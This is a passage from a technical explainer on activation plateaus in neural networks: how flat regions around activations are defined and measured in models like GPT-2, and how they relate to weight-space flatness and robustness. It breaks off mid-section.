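# Flat regions in neural network outputs and their relation to robustness

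## What plateaus, activation regions and robustness are

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a chain of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the activation at that layer. Changing this vector usually changes the output, but in trained networks small changes, or perturbations, often have very little effect. Around an activation produced by real data, the output stays nearly the same until the perturbation reaches a certain size, and then it changes quickly. An activation plateau, or plateau, is a region around an activation where the output is nearly constant. A boundary is the narrow zone between two plateaus, where the output changes quickly.

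Heimersheim and Mendel introduced the term "activation plateaus" in July 2024, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, for an effect they saw when they perturbed activations of the language model GPT-2. Two related terms are based on different measurements. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, find "stable regions" by moving in a straight line from one activation to another and recording how far the output moves. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, look for "basins", where the output moves slowly as they rotate an activation at constant length.

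A network may give almost the same output when noise disturbs its activations. Whether this makes it hard to fool depends on what "flat" and "robust" mean, and both words have several meanings in the literature.

### Layers, activations and activation functions

A neural network is a composition of layers, f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1, in which f_1 takes the input x and each later layer takes the output of the one before it. If a is the activation after some layer, the remaining layers form a function F with F(a) = f(x). A perturbation experiment adds δ to a and measures the response, which is the distance between F(a + δ) and F(a).

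Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token position a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, here also called an MLP block). Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream and adds its output back into the stream. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP works on each position separately. At the end, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token. Because of attention, F also depends on the activations at the other positions. Studies that perturb only the last position leave the activations at earlier positions unchanged.

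The MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where the W's are matrices of trained weights and the b's are trained offsets. Each row of W_in gives one number z, the input to one hidden unit, and φ is the activation function, a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each z separately. By Elhage and colleagues' count, an MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden units as the residual stream has dimensions. Nonlinearity is what makes plateaus possible at all. If F were linear, the response would depend on δ alone and would be the same around every activation, so no activation could sit on flatter ground than another.

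Four activation functions recur in the experiments. In the table, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid.

| Function | Formula | Large negative z | Large positive z | Slope at z = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | exactly 0 | z | 0 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | tends to 0 from below | approaches z | −0.012 |
| SiLU | z·σ(z) | tends to 0 from below, more slowly | approaches z | −0.088 |
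| tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | tends to −1 | tends to 1 | 0.010 |

ReLU multiplies its input z by 0 or 1, depending on the sign of z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, replaced this switch with the smooth factor Φ(z). Programs often approximate GELU, and one approximation that Hendrycks and Gimpel give is z·σ(1.702z). *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, notes that GELU and SiLU are similar. SiLU is z·σ(z), so its transition is more gradual than GELU's. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) proves that both functions are negative for every z below 0, and that as z decreases from 0 they dip to a minimum and then climb back towards 0. Among these functions, only ReLU has an interval where the slope is exactly zero, though tanh comes close at both ends, where it levels off.

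In a plain chain of layers without a residual stream, hidden units on flat stretches of their activation function stop a perturbation. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the perturbation past the MLP, so a flatter activation function does not necessarily give a flatter network. The stream after the MLP is x + MLP(x). If every hidden unit is on a flat stretch, MLP(x + δ) equals MLP(x), and the whole perturbation δ reaches the next block. To shrink δ, the MLP has to add something that partly cancels it, which requires some units to respond to δ. Alternatively, later layers may happen to be insensitive to the direction of δ.

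### Where the perturbation enters

Tokens are discrete, so there is no token a tenth of the way from "mist" to "dust". Activations can be varied continuously, so language-model studies mostly perturb an intermediate activation, usually an early one. For example, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturb the residual stream at layer 2 by default and measure the response at the second-to-last layer, after the perturbation has passed through nearly the whole network.

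Most image studies perturb the input itself, because pixels are already numbers. Perturbing the output of a layer is also harder in a convolutional image network, because its layers pass on feature maps, grids in which neighbouring values depend on each other. In the thesis proposal *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, Nonaka (2026) doubts that it is reasonable to flatten such a grid into one long vector, and suggests perturbing local patches or adding correlated noise.

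A perturbation of the pixels passes through every layer, and the early layers may amplify or damp it before it reaches the layer where a language-model study would perturb the activations. Perturbing an activation directly skips those early layers, and it can also put the network into a state that no text would produce. The width of a plateau in activation space therefore does not translate directly into a tolerance for altered pixels or words.

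### Plateaus and activation regions

Two ReLU units are enough to build two plateaus with a boundary between them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Below x = 0 both units are off and f is 0. Between 0 and 1 only ReLU(x) is on, so f equals x and rises with slope 1. Above 1 both units are on, and f = x − (x − 1) = 1. Both units respond to every change in x on this upper plateau, but the output is flat because their responses cancel. Increasing k in k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x − 1/k) makes the boundary between the plateaus arbitrarily sharp, since the function still rises from 0 to 1 but over a width of 1/k.

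An activation region, also called a linear region or polytope, is a set of inputs for which the same ReLU units are on. Within a region, each unit either always outputs 0 or always passes its input along, so the network computes an affine function there (a matrix times the input plus a constant). The example has three activation regions: x below 0, x between 0 and 1, and x above 1. The outer two are plateaus and the middle one is the boundary. The slope is constant within each region, but it can be as steep as k.

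A plateau also doesn't have to be a single activation region. Adding a third unit, 0.001·ReLU(x − 5), to the example creates a kink at x = 5 that splits the upper plateau into two activation regions. Beyond the kink, the output rises by 0.001 per unit of x. This is still flat for most purposes, but calling it flat requires a tolerance, which Nonaka includes in a formal definition. The definition starts with the set of all points whose output lies within a chosen radius r of F(a). The plateau of a is the connected piece of this set that contains a. In the two-unit example with r = 0.1, the plateau of a = 3 is every x above 0.9, and the plateau of a = −1 is every x below 0.1. With any r greater than 1, a single plateau covers the whole line. Nonaka proves that a larger radius never gives a smaller plateau.

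Under this definition, every activation of every continuous network has a plateau of some size, however steep the function. Nonaka points out that this is true even if the network's weights are random and untrained. Finding a plateau is therefore not a discovery, and empirical claims have to be comparative. The claim must be either that the output changes less around natural activations (those produced by real text or images) than around comparable artificial vectors, or that it hardly changes at first and then changes abruptly.

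Plateaus seem to be much larger than activation regions in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters. Janiak and colleagues moved the model's activation in a straight line between two prompts. When the prompts had dissimilar meanings, the output appeared to cross one boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer (hidden values that scale other hidden values) changed sign. The count compares only the two ends of the path in a single layer, so it misses gates that flipped and flipped back, and Janiak and colleagues describe it as a weak lower bound. The gates are also smooth, so a change of sign is only analogous to crossing into another activation region, but these details are unlikely to explain a difference of one against hundreds. Counting activation regions therefore gives little idea of how flat the network is.

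### Flatness in weight space

A large literature uses "flat" in a different sense, to describe how little the loss changes when the weights change and the inputs stay fixed. The loss is the average error on the training data, which training lowers by adjusting the weights. In *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) describe the classical measure of this weight-space flatness as the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Researchers study it because they have repeatedly found that networks with flatter loss tend to do better on new data from the same source.

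A network can become sharper in weight space without changing any output. For example, if we multiply w_1 by 10 and divide w_2 by 10 in w_2·ReLU(w_1·x), the function stays the same for every x, because ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z). Its plateaus in input space therefore stay the same too. But adding 0.01 to w_2 now changes the output ten times as much as before. Petzka and colleagues designed their flatness measure so that this kind of rescaling doesn't change it.

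There is a real bridge between the two kinds of flatness, and Petzka and colleagues' argument rests on it. Suppose a layer with weights w receives the features φ(x), here meaning the activation that enters the layer. For any matrix A,

w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (w + wA)φ(x),

so changing the features by Aφ(x) has the same effect as changing the weights by wA. The bridge is narrower than it looks. It connects one layer's weights to that layer's input, it applies the same A to every example, and the quantity that stays flat is a loss averaged over the training sample. One input with a boundary very close to it would barely show in such an average. Petzka and colleagues also need the correct labels to be constant in a neighbourhood of each example before they can derive good performance on new data from flatness.

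### Senses of robustness

A robust network keeps working under disturbance, which can be random or chosen to do harm. Random robustness is stability of the output under random perturbations, such as Gaussian noise on the pixels or a step in a random direction from an activation. Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, is stability under the most damaging perturbation of a given size, which an attacker or an optimisation procedure searches for.

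The gap between random and worst-case robustness can be large on the same plateau. Suppose a network's output depends on a single direction in activation space and stays flat until the activation has moved a distance t along it. The worst perturbation points along this direction and reaches the boundary at length t. A random perturbation in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any given direction, so it must be about √d times as long to reach the boundary. In GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, that is a factor of about 28. An experimenter who tried only random directions would correctly find that the plateau is very wide in those directions, but would miss the much closer boundary that an attacker could reach.

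Natural corruption includes fog or blur in a photograph, compression artefacts, and misspellings in a text. It is not designed to do harm, but it has structure that random noise lacks, and it is often large. A blurred photograph can be far from the original in total pixel change, even though a person sees the same scene. The network's output may be flat in a small neighbourhood of the original without being flat as far out as the blurred photograph.

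Finlayson and colleagues study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They call language models robust because their text usually stays coherent when the models are steered. Steering is meant to change the content of the text, so stability here cannot mean an unchanged output, and a wide plateau may even make steering harder.

In all of these cases, a stable output is not necessarily a correct one. A network that returned the same answer to every input would be flat everywhere and useless. For a classifier, usually only the class with the highest score matters. If the top two scores are 9 and 2, each can move by 3 without changing the label. If they are 5.1 and 5.0, a shift of 0.2 in one of them can change the label, even though the output vector has hardly moved.

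The central question is whether flatness in one sense predicts robustness in another. The plateau experiments on language models mostly measure the response to random or chosen perturbations of an early activation. Robustness to attacks on an image classifier, or to strange text given to a language model, concerns the worst case or natural corruption, usually of the input. A wide plateau around an activation is direct evidence of stability only for the perturbations the experimenter tried, at the layer where they tried them. Any broader claim about robustness needs either an argument that connects the two or a comparison across networks showing that flatter ones are also more robust.

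## How flatness is measured

Experimenters can plot a network's response against perturbation size by repeating a perturbation experiment with larger and larger perturbations. The shape of the curve depends on the path the activation takes, the layer where they measure the response, and the distance metric they use to compare outputs. Most studies reduce the curve to a single number, and the choice of number can change which of two networks counts as flatter.

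### The path

The simplest path is a straight line, a + s·d, where a is the starting activation, d is a direction of length 1 and s is the distance travelled. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, took 100 steps of length 0.5 from activations of GPT-2 small. The total distance of 50 is slightly less than the length of a typical activation there, which is about 56.

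A straight path changes the length of the activation as well as its direction. If d is at right angles to a, and s equals the length of a, the activation has turned by 45° and grown by 41%. Further along the path, the activation keeps getting longer, but the turn never reaches 90°. Finlayson and colleagues had trouble with this in early trials. In models that normalise what each block adds to the residual stream, a very long activation x receives an addition of limited size, so the block's output approaches x + c for some constant c. Far along a straight path, such a model therefore passes the perturbation on, regardless of any plateaus closer to a.

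A rotation keeps the length constant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turn the activation a by an angle θ towards a direction d with

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d_⊥ / ‖d_⊥‖,

where d_⊥ is what remains of d after subtracting its component along a. At θ = 0 the activation is unchanged, at 90° nothing of it is left, and at 180° it has become −a. The straight-line distance covered is 2‖a‖ sin(θ/2). For an activation of length 56, a turn of 20° covers about 19 and a turn of 60° covers 56.

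*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the effects of changing angle and length in Pythia language models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Small changes of angle raised the language-modelling loss up to 42.9 times as much as changes of length did. However, changes of length did more damage on a test of subject-verb agreement, and models with other architectures behaved differently. A straight path mixes both effects in proportions that shift along the way. Some conclusions don't depend on this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated their comparison of directions using straight paths and got the same result.

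Many experiments move from a towards another activation b, so d points along b − a. A step in this direction adds some of b and removes some of a. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions containing −a change the output more, on average, than directions that don't. Comparing a direction towards another activation with a random direction is therefore fair only if both subtract a or neither does. Rotation removes this particular difference because its formula discards any part of d that lies along a.

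A path can also run from one activation, A, to another, B. Janiak and colleagues use the straight line A + α(B − A), for α from 0 to 1. They argue that in such a high-dimensional space, most of these lines stay close to the sphere near which real activations lie. How close a line stays depends on the angle between A and B, however many dimensions there are. If A and B have the same length, the midpoint has 97% of that length when they are 30° apart and 71% when they are 90° apart.

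Spherical interpolation avoids the dip. For two activations of equal length with an angle ω between them, it is

a(t) = [sin((1 − t)ω) · A + sin(tω) · B] / sin ω,

with t going from 0 to 1. This is the rotation from A towards B, stopped when it arrives. If the lengths differ, the experimenter can interpolate the directions in this way and let the length change evenly from ‖A‖ to ‖B‖.

The end of such a path isn't always a state that occurs in an ordinary run of the network. Janiak and colleagues replace only the activation at the last token of prompt A. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, the run at α = 1 is the same as an ordinary run on prompt B. If the prompts are unrelated, the run combines the last-token activation from prompt B with the context of prompt A.

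The units used to measure distance along the path can change a result. Giglemiani and colleagues moved real activations towards artificial ones built by several recipes, and checked whether the response rose most steeply at the same point as in moves towards real activations. They scored the mismatch from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. With steps of fixed length, a recipe that copied the geometry of real activations scored 0.11 and a recipe that combined components at random scored 0.39. When they measured position as a percentage of the way to the target instead, the scores were 0.22 and 0.19, so the random recipe matched slightly better.

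### The layer and the metric

Most experimenters measure the response at a late layer, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoid the last one because it behaves atypically. Finlayson and colleagues often measure it after only a few blocks, for example after layers 16 to 19 of Llama. A curve that is flat at one layer may not be flat at another.

A response measured in the residual stream includes the perturbation δ itself. If every later block added what it would have added without δ, the L2 response would equal the length of δ. In a plot of L2 response against the length of δ, a slope of 1 therefore means the network has passed the perturbation along, and a slope below 1 means the network has damped it. Comparing this baseline across layers requires care because natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, as Finlayson and colleagues note, so the same L2 distance is a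 smaller relative change late in the network than early on.

L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance ‖F(a + δ) − F(a)‖. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two outputs, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. KL divergence compares the model's probabilities for the next token. If p_i is the original probability of token i and q_i is its probability after the perturbation, then

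KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i),

which is 0 when the probabilities haven't changed. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, so the KL divergence is 0 even though the logits have moved in L2 distance.

KL divergence can make a network appear to have a plateau when it has none. Suppose two possible tokens have equal probability, and the perturbation steadily raises the logit of one of them. The KL divergence is 0.005 when the logit has risen by 0.2, and 0.43 when it has risen by 2. A tenfold larger change in the logit produces an 87-fold larger divergence, so the curve starts flat and then bends upwards even though the logit rises at a constant rate. Giglemiani and colleagues still saw a step-like curve in GPT-2 when they perturbed the residual stream just before the final matrix, where no later layers could correct the perturbation.

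Cosine distance bends in the same way. It is 0.015 when the output turns by 10° and 0.060, four times as much, when the output turns by 20°. L2 distance doesn't have this problem, since it gives a straight line for a linear network. Using L2, Giglemiani and colleagues found that the early part of the curve in GPT-2 is usually a gentle slope, not flat.

The flat start of a single KL divergence curve is weak evidence for a plateau, but comparing KL curves can still be useful. Heimersheim and Mendel measured KL divergence around real activations and around random artificial ones. The metric affects the shape of both curves, so it alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Heimersheim and Mendel also saw this difference in L2 and cosine distance.

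### The plateau as a set

The formal definition of a plateau by Nonaka, from an undergraduate thesis proposal, gives a way to relate these measurements to each other. In symbols, it is

P_r(a) = the connected component of F⁻¹(B_r(F(a))) that contains a.

Here B_r(F(a)) is the open ball of radius r around the original output, and its preimage under F, written F⁻¹(B_r(F(a))), is the set of all activations that the network maps into the ball. The preimage can consist of several separate pieces. For example, if F(x) = |x|, a = 1 and r = 0.5, the ball contains the outputs between 0.5 and 1.5, so the preimage has one piece from 0.5 to 1.5 and another from −1.5 to −0.5. Only the first piece, which contains a, is the plateau of a.

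The plateau for a larger r contains the plateau for a smaller r, because the smaller plateau is connected and contains a, and the network maps all of it into the larger ball. Nonaka proposes using this to draw contour lines around an activation, one for each radius. A plateau can grow abruptly as r increases. In the example with |x|, the two pieces of the preimage merge as soon as r exceeds 1, and the plateau expands to include the negative side.

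Nonaka also proves that if the output balls around F(a) and F(b) don't overlap, the two plateaus don't overlap, because the output of any shared point would have to be in both balls. If both balls have radius r, the plateaus are separate whenever the outputs are at least 2r apart. The proposal rules out KL divergence as the distance because it isn't symmetric, meaning that KL(p‖q) generally differs from KL(q‖p). But the nesting argument doesn't use symmetry, so plateaus based on KL divergence from the original output would also nest.

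Nobody can map P_r(a) completely in a real model. In GPT-2 small, a grid with just two points per dimension would have 2^768 points. An experiment can instead follow a path from a and record where the response first reaches r. The path first leaves P_r(a) there, so a threshold-crossing measure finds one point on the edge of the plateau. Testing more paths finds more edge points, but the edge could still be closer to a somewhere between them.

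### Threshold-crossing measures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim apply the same rotation to activations from 30 prompts and take the median L2 response, R(θ; d), at each angle θ. Their plateau-breaking angle is the smallest θ at which this median exceeds a threshold T. It therefore describes a typical activation, and isn't necessarily where any single activation's plateau ends.

They compare directions in pairs, and each pair has its own threshold:

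T = f · min( max_θ R(θ; d₁), max_θ R(θ; d₂) ), with f = 0.5.

The threshold T is half the smaller of two values, the largest median response along d₁ and the largest along d₂. If these values are 100 and 40, T is 20. Both curves are certain to cross this threshold. For a pair of directions related to wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, T was about 139.

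Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried a single global threshold, a fixed fraction of the median height that the response reaches along random directions. They dropped it because it left most of their fits ill-defined. With KL divergence as the metric, the sensitivities of different directions varied by a factor of up to about 70. Suppose the response reaches a maximum of 70 along one direction and 1 along another. A threshold of 35 suits the first direction, but the response along the second never reaches it. Both responses reach a threshold of 0.5, but the first does so almost immediately, at less than 1% of its maximum.

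With a pairwise threshold, angles from different pairs aren't comparable. If we now pair d₁ with a direction along which the response reaches 80, T rises from 20 to 40, and the plateau-breaking angle of d₁ grows even though the network hasn't changed. This is harmless when we compare a mixture of d₁ and d₂ with d₁ and d₂ themselves, but it would be a serious problem if we wanted to rank all directions or several networks.

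Fixed thresholds are simpler. Heimersheim and Mendel used a KL divergence of 0.5 in some of their tests. Giglemiani and colleagues compared the surroundings of real and artificial activations by counting the steps until the L2 response after the final layer crossed 20. They chose 20 because it separated the types of activation well. This is a reasonable way to find a difference, but it gives no independent reason to prefer 20 to 10 or 40.

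Giglemiani and colleagues also recorded the first step at which the slope of the curve differed from its initial slope by more than 10%, which avoids having to choose a level of response. However, this measures how long the curve stays straight, and a straight curve can be steep. Some of their artificial activations had longer straight stretches than real ones, apparently because the response rose more steeply from the start, so the same change in slope was a smaller percentage of the initial slope.

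### Relative distance and boundary sharpness

When a path runs between two activations, the outputs at its two ends can serve as a ruler. Call these outputs A and B. The relative distance of an output x is

‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖),

which is 0 at A and 1 at B. If the network is linear, or affine, and the path is a straight line, a fraction α of the way along the path gives an output a fraction α of the way from A to B. With D as the distance between A and B, the relative distance is αD / (αD + (1 − α)D) = α. The plot is a straight diagonal line, and any flat stretch in it comes from the network's nonlinearity. Under spherical interpolation the diagonal is only approximate. For a network that passes its input through unchanged, and two activations of equal length at right angles, the relative distance a quarter of the way along is 0.26.

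Janiak and colleagues use a different ratio, d(α)/d(1), where d(α) is the L2 distance from the starting output. Like relative distance, it gives the diagonal for a linear network. The two ratios differ when the output leaves the line between A and B. For example, let A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and the output x = (0.5, 5). Because x is equally far from A and B, its relative distance is 0.5, the same as if it were halfway between them. The ratio of Janiak and colleagues is about 5.0, which shows that x is far from both A and B.

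Janiak and colleagues measure how sharp a boundary is by the maximum slope of d(α)/d(1). The curve rises from 0 to 1 over a path of length 1, so its average slope is 1 and its maximum slope is at least 1. A maximum slope of exactly 1 means the change is perfectly even. They compute the maximum for each pair of prompts and then take the median over pairs. Averaging the curves first would blur sharp jumps that occur at different places.

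The spacing of the measurements limits the slope they can detect. Janiak and colleagues use 50 values of α, which leaves 49 gaps, so a curve that rises from 0 to 1 without falling can't have a measured slope above 49, even if the true boundary is much sharper. A high maximum slope also doesn't guarantee that the curve is flat on either side. If such a curve has a slope of 10 over a width of 0.1, that section accounts for the entire rise, and the rest must be flat. If it has the same slope over a width of only 0.02, that section accounts for a fifth of the rise, and the rest of the curve can climb steadily at a slope of about 0.8.

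A straight diagonal could mean either that the network has no plateaus along the path or that both ends lie on the same plateau. The ratio runs from 0 to 1 even if A and B are only 0.01 apart, so a tiny change can fill the plot. Janiak and colleagues favour the second explanation for prompts with similar meanings, but we can't distinguish the two cases from the ratio alone. We also need the absolute distance d(1).

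### Switching surfaces and local measures

In a ReLU network, one can also measure how far an input is from the point where the network's formula changes. A ReLU unit with weights w and offset b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. The distance from x to this surface is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), we have w·x + b = 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 and ‖w‖ = 5, so the distance is 8/5 = 1.6. The same formula works for units in deeper layers if w and b describe how the unit's input depends on x within the current activation region. The smallest distance over all units is the exact distance to the edge of that region.

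The distance from x to the nearest switching surface is a poor measure of plateau width, because the output can change steeply inside an activation region and one plateau can span many regions. Adding a ReLU unit with an outgoing weight of 0 can bring the nearest switching surface arbitrarily close to x without affecting the output. Networks that use GELU or SiLU have no exact switching surfaces, so one can at best count sign changes.

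The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output F with respect to the activation (or input) a, so that F(a + δ) ≈ F(a) + Jδ for a very small δ. The Jacobian norm measures sensitivity at a. One common version, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which J stretches any vector, which corresponds to the worst-case perturbation. Another, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and dividing it by √d gives the typical stretch for a random direction in d dimensions.

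The spectral and Frobenius norms of the Jacobian can rank networks in opposite orders. Suppose that, in 768 dimensions, network A multiplies perturbations along one direction by 10 and removes those along all others, while network B leaves every perturbation unchanged. The spectral norm is 10 for A and 1 for B. The Frobenius norm is 10 for A and 27.7 for B, and a random perturbation is typically multiplied by 0.36 in A and by 1 in B. A is therefore flatter under random noise but ten times as sensitive to the worst perturbation.

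The Jacobian norm at a point doesn't measure the width of a plateau. In the function k·ReLU(x) − k·ReLU(x − 1/k), the derivative is 0 both at x = −100 and at x = −0.001, which is only 0.001 from the boundary. Finding boundaries with local measurements requires repeating them along a path. Finlayson and colleagues do this on a circle. They write the rotation as γ(θ), pass each point through a block of layers f to get the curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)), and compute the speed ‖dη/dθ‖. The layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the speed is low and spread them apart where it is high. If f left every point unchanged, the speed would be constant at ‖a‖, the radius of the circle.

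A velocity barrier is the peak in the output's speed between two activations, measured along a circle that passes through both. The peak is how high the speed rises between the minimum near one activation and the minimum near the other, and it counts as 0 if both activations share one basin. High speed usually means that the output is moving away from its original value, F(a), but an output that circles F(a) at a constant distance has a high speed and a constant response.

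Finlayson and colleagues extend this idea to two directions at once by measuring how much the layers enlarge or shrink a small patch of a sphere's surface. The resulting maps are informative, but area can hide sensitivity. If the layers scale the patch by a factor of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in the other, its area shrinks to a tenth despite the large stretch in the first direction.

They also record norm growth, the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Norm growth helps distinguish natural from artificial activations, but it doesn't measure flatness, since a block's output could point in a completely different direction from its input and still have the same length.

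### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

A simple example compares two networks along a path on which α runs from 0 to 1. In network A the response is R = α, so it rises evenly and has no plateau. In network B the response is 0 up to α = 0.4, rises linearly to 1 at α = 0.5, and stays there, which gives a clear plateau with a sharp boundary.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing point at threshold 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
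| Crossing point at threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Crossing point at threshold 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Slope at α = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum slope | 1 | 10 |

Network B tolerates the larger perturbation at a threshold of 0.3, but network A does at 0.6. The order switches at a threshold of about 0.44, which both networks cross at α = 0.44. Half of the maximum response, which looks like a natural choice of threshold, is 0.5 here and favours network A, the one without a plateau.

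Either ranking can be correct, depending on how large a response must be to cause an error. Network B is safer if a response of 0.3 is enough, and network A is safer if it takes a response of 0.6. Researchers who report a single threshold implicitly decide how much change in the output matters. They can avoid this by reporting the crossing points for a range of thresholds, or the whole curve.

The scale of the output has a similar effect. Multiplying all outputs of network A by 10 makes it cross a fixed L2 threshold of 0.3 at α = 0.03 instead of 0.30. Its relative distance doesn't change, because the factor of 10 cancels in the ratio. This factor may have no practical meaning in a transformer, since many models normalise the length of the residual stream just before they compute the logits. Two such models could give identical predictions even though their final residual streams and L2 responses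 differ tenfold.

### Comparing different networks

Most of these measures allow a fair comparison between two activations in the same network when the layers are fixed. Comparing two networks is harder because their activations and outputs may have different scales.

| Measure | What it can compare across networks | What it can't compare |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed L2 threshold | Tolerance, if the outputs share a scale | Networks with different output scales |
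| Fixed KL threshold | Changes in prediction over the same set of tokens | Models with different vocabularies |
| Threshold at a fraction of the maximum | The shape of the response curve | How far the output moves in total |
| Relative distance, maximum slope | The sharpness of the change between matched prompts | The absolute size of the change |
| Distance to a switching surface | The size of activation regions in ReLU networks | The flatness of the output |
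| Jacobian norm | Sensitivity to tiny perturbations, in shared units | The width of plateaus |
| Speed along a circle | Where the output moves fast or slowly | Raw speeds, if activation lengths differ |

Flatness can be measured in the same units across image classifiers, because every network receives the same pixels. The scale of activations inside a network is arbitrary, because the rescaling that makes a network sharper in weight space without changing its function also rescales its activations. If this rescaling makes the activations at one layer ten times larger, the Jacobian norm with respect to them falls to a tenth, and every plateau becomes ten times as wide in L2 distance. Angles stay the same, which is a good reason to prefer them for comparing language models.

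Measuring perturbations by angle doesn't correct for differences in width and depth between networks. Janiak and colleagues compare OLMo-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream and 16 layers, with OLMo-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers. A random rotation by the same angle typically has a component along any given sensitive direction that is 1.4 times smaller in the larger model, which could make its plateaus look wider. They avoid this problem by moving between real activations, but they perturb the activations after the first layer and measure the response after the last, so the perturbation passes through 15 layers in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. A sharper boundary in the larger model may therefore be due to its depth.

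## Theoretical reasons for a network to be flat around some activations

### What continuity guarantees

Every activation a of a continuous network has a plateau of some size. Nonaka shows this by working backwards from a ball of radius r around the output F(a). The last layer is continuous, so it maps some ball around its input into this output ball. The layer before it is also continuous, so it maps some ball around its input into the ball just found. Repeating this for every layer gives a ball around a that the network maps into the output ball.

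This ball can be extremely small. Suppose r is 1 and each of 12 layers stretches perturbations by a factor of 3. The ball around the last layer's input then has radius 1/3, the one before it 1/9, and the ball around a has radius 1/3¹², or about 0.000002. If each layer halves perturbations instead, the network is still continuous, but the ball around a has radius 4,096.

Contrary to Nonaka's suggestion, this argument doesn't explain why plateaus grow as more layers separate the perturbation from the output, because every extra layer in the stretching network makes the guaranteed ball three times smaller. An explanation has to involve the weights, because continuity holds everywhere, even in untrained networks, and so can't explain why plateaus would be larger around natural activations than around artificial ones either.

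### How one layer can be flat

For a small perturbation, the response of an MLP layer depends on its Jacobian. The layer computes W_out φ(z) + b_out, where z = W_in x + b_in. If we change x by a small δ, the input to hidden unit k changes by w_k·δ, where w_k is row k of W_in. The unit's output changes by φ′(z_k) times that amount, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. The unit then passes this change on to the layer's output along u_k, which is column k of W_out. Adding up the hidden units gives

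Jδ = Σ_k φ′(z_k) (w_k·δ) u_k,

or, in matrix form,

J = W_out D W_in,

where D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes φ′(z_1), φ′(z_2) and so on along its diagonal.

The Jacobian can be small because the slopes in D are small, which happens when hidden units are off or saturated (on a part of the activation function that has levelled off). It can also be small because the weights are small, or because the terms of the sum cancel even if each is large, as they do on the upper plateau of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

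W_in and W_out are the same for every activation, and only D depends on x. Small weights alone therefore make a layer flat everywhere and can't explain a difference in flatness between natural and artificial activations. Within one layer, any such difference must come from D, either because more units have small slopes around natural activations or because the contributions of the units that respond there cancel.

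The activation functions differ in how small their slopes become:

| Function | Slope at −5 | Slope at −2 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | jumps from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| GELU | −0.000007 | −0.085 | 0.5 | 1.085 |
| SiLU | −0.027 | −0.091 | 0.5 | 1.091 |
| tanh | 0.0002 | 0.071 | 1 | 0.071 |

At −2, GELU and SiLU have almost the same negative slope, so a small increase in z lowers the unit's output. At −5, GELU is practically flat, while SiLU still has about a third of the slope it had at −2.

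The leak through SiLU units that are nominally off may matter less than the table suggests. Suppose a layer has 3,000 hidden units, 300 at z = 2 and 2,700 at z = −2, with independent random weights of similar size. The combined size of their contributions is then the square root of the sum of squares. The 300 units at z = 2, each with a slope of 1.091, contribute √(300 × 1.091²) ≈ 18.9. Adding the other 2,700 raises the total to only 19.5, about 3% more. Trained weights aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a few units with large slopes can outweigh many with small ones.

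D is constant within a ReLU activation region because the same units stay on, but the region can still be steep. Even in a steep region, the response can be exactly zero in some directions. If a ReLU layer has 768 inputs and 500 of its hidden units are on, Jδ depends only on the 500 numbers w_k·δ for those units. These numbers are all zero in at least 268 independent directions, so a step in one of these directions doesn't change the output until it switches another unit on.

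If we ignore the normalisation of the MLP's input, the residual stream after a transformer's MLP has the Jacobian I + W_out D W_in, where I is the identity matrix. The MLP therefore removes a perturbation δ completely only if W_out D W_in δ = −δ. Removing perturbations in every direction in GPT-2 small would take at least 768 hidden units with nonzero slopes, a quarter of the units in each MLP layer.

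### How repeated layers sharpen a boundary

One layer doesn't need to remove a perturbation completely if many layers each remove part of it. A one-dimensional stand-in for a residual layer is

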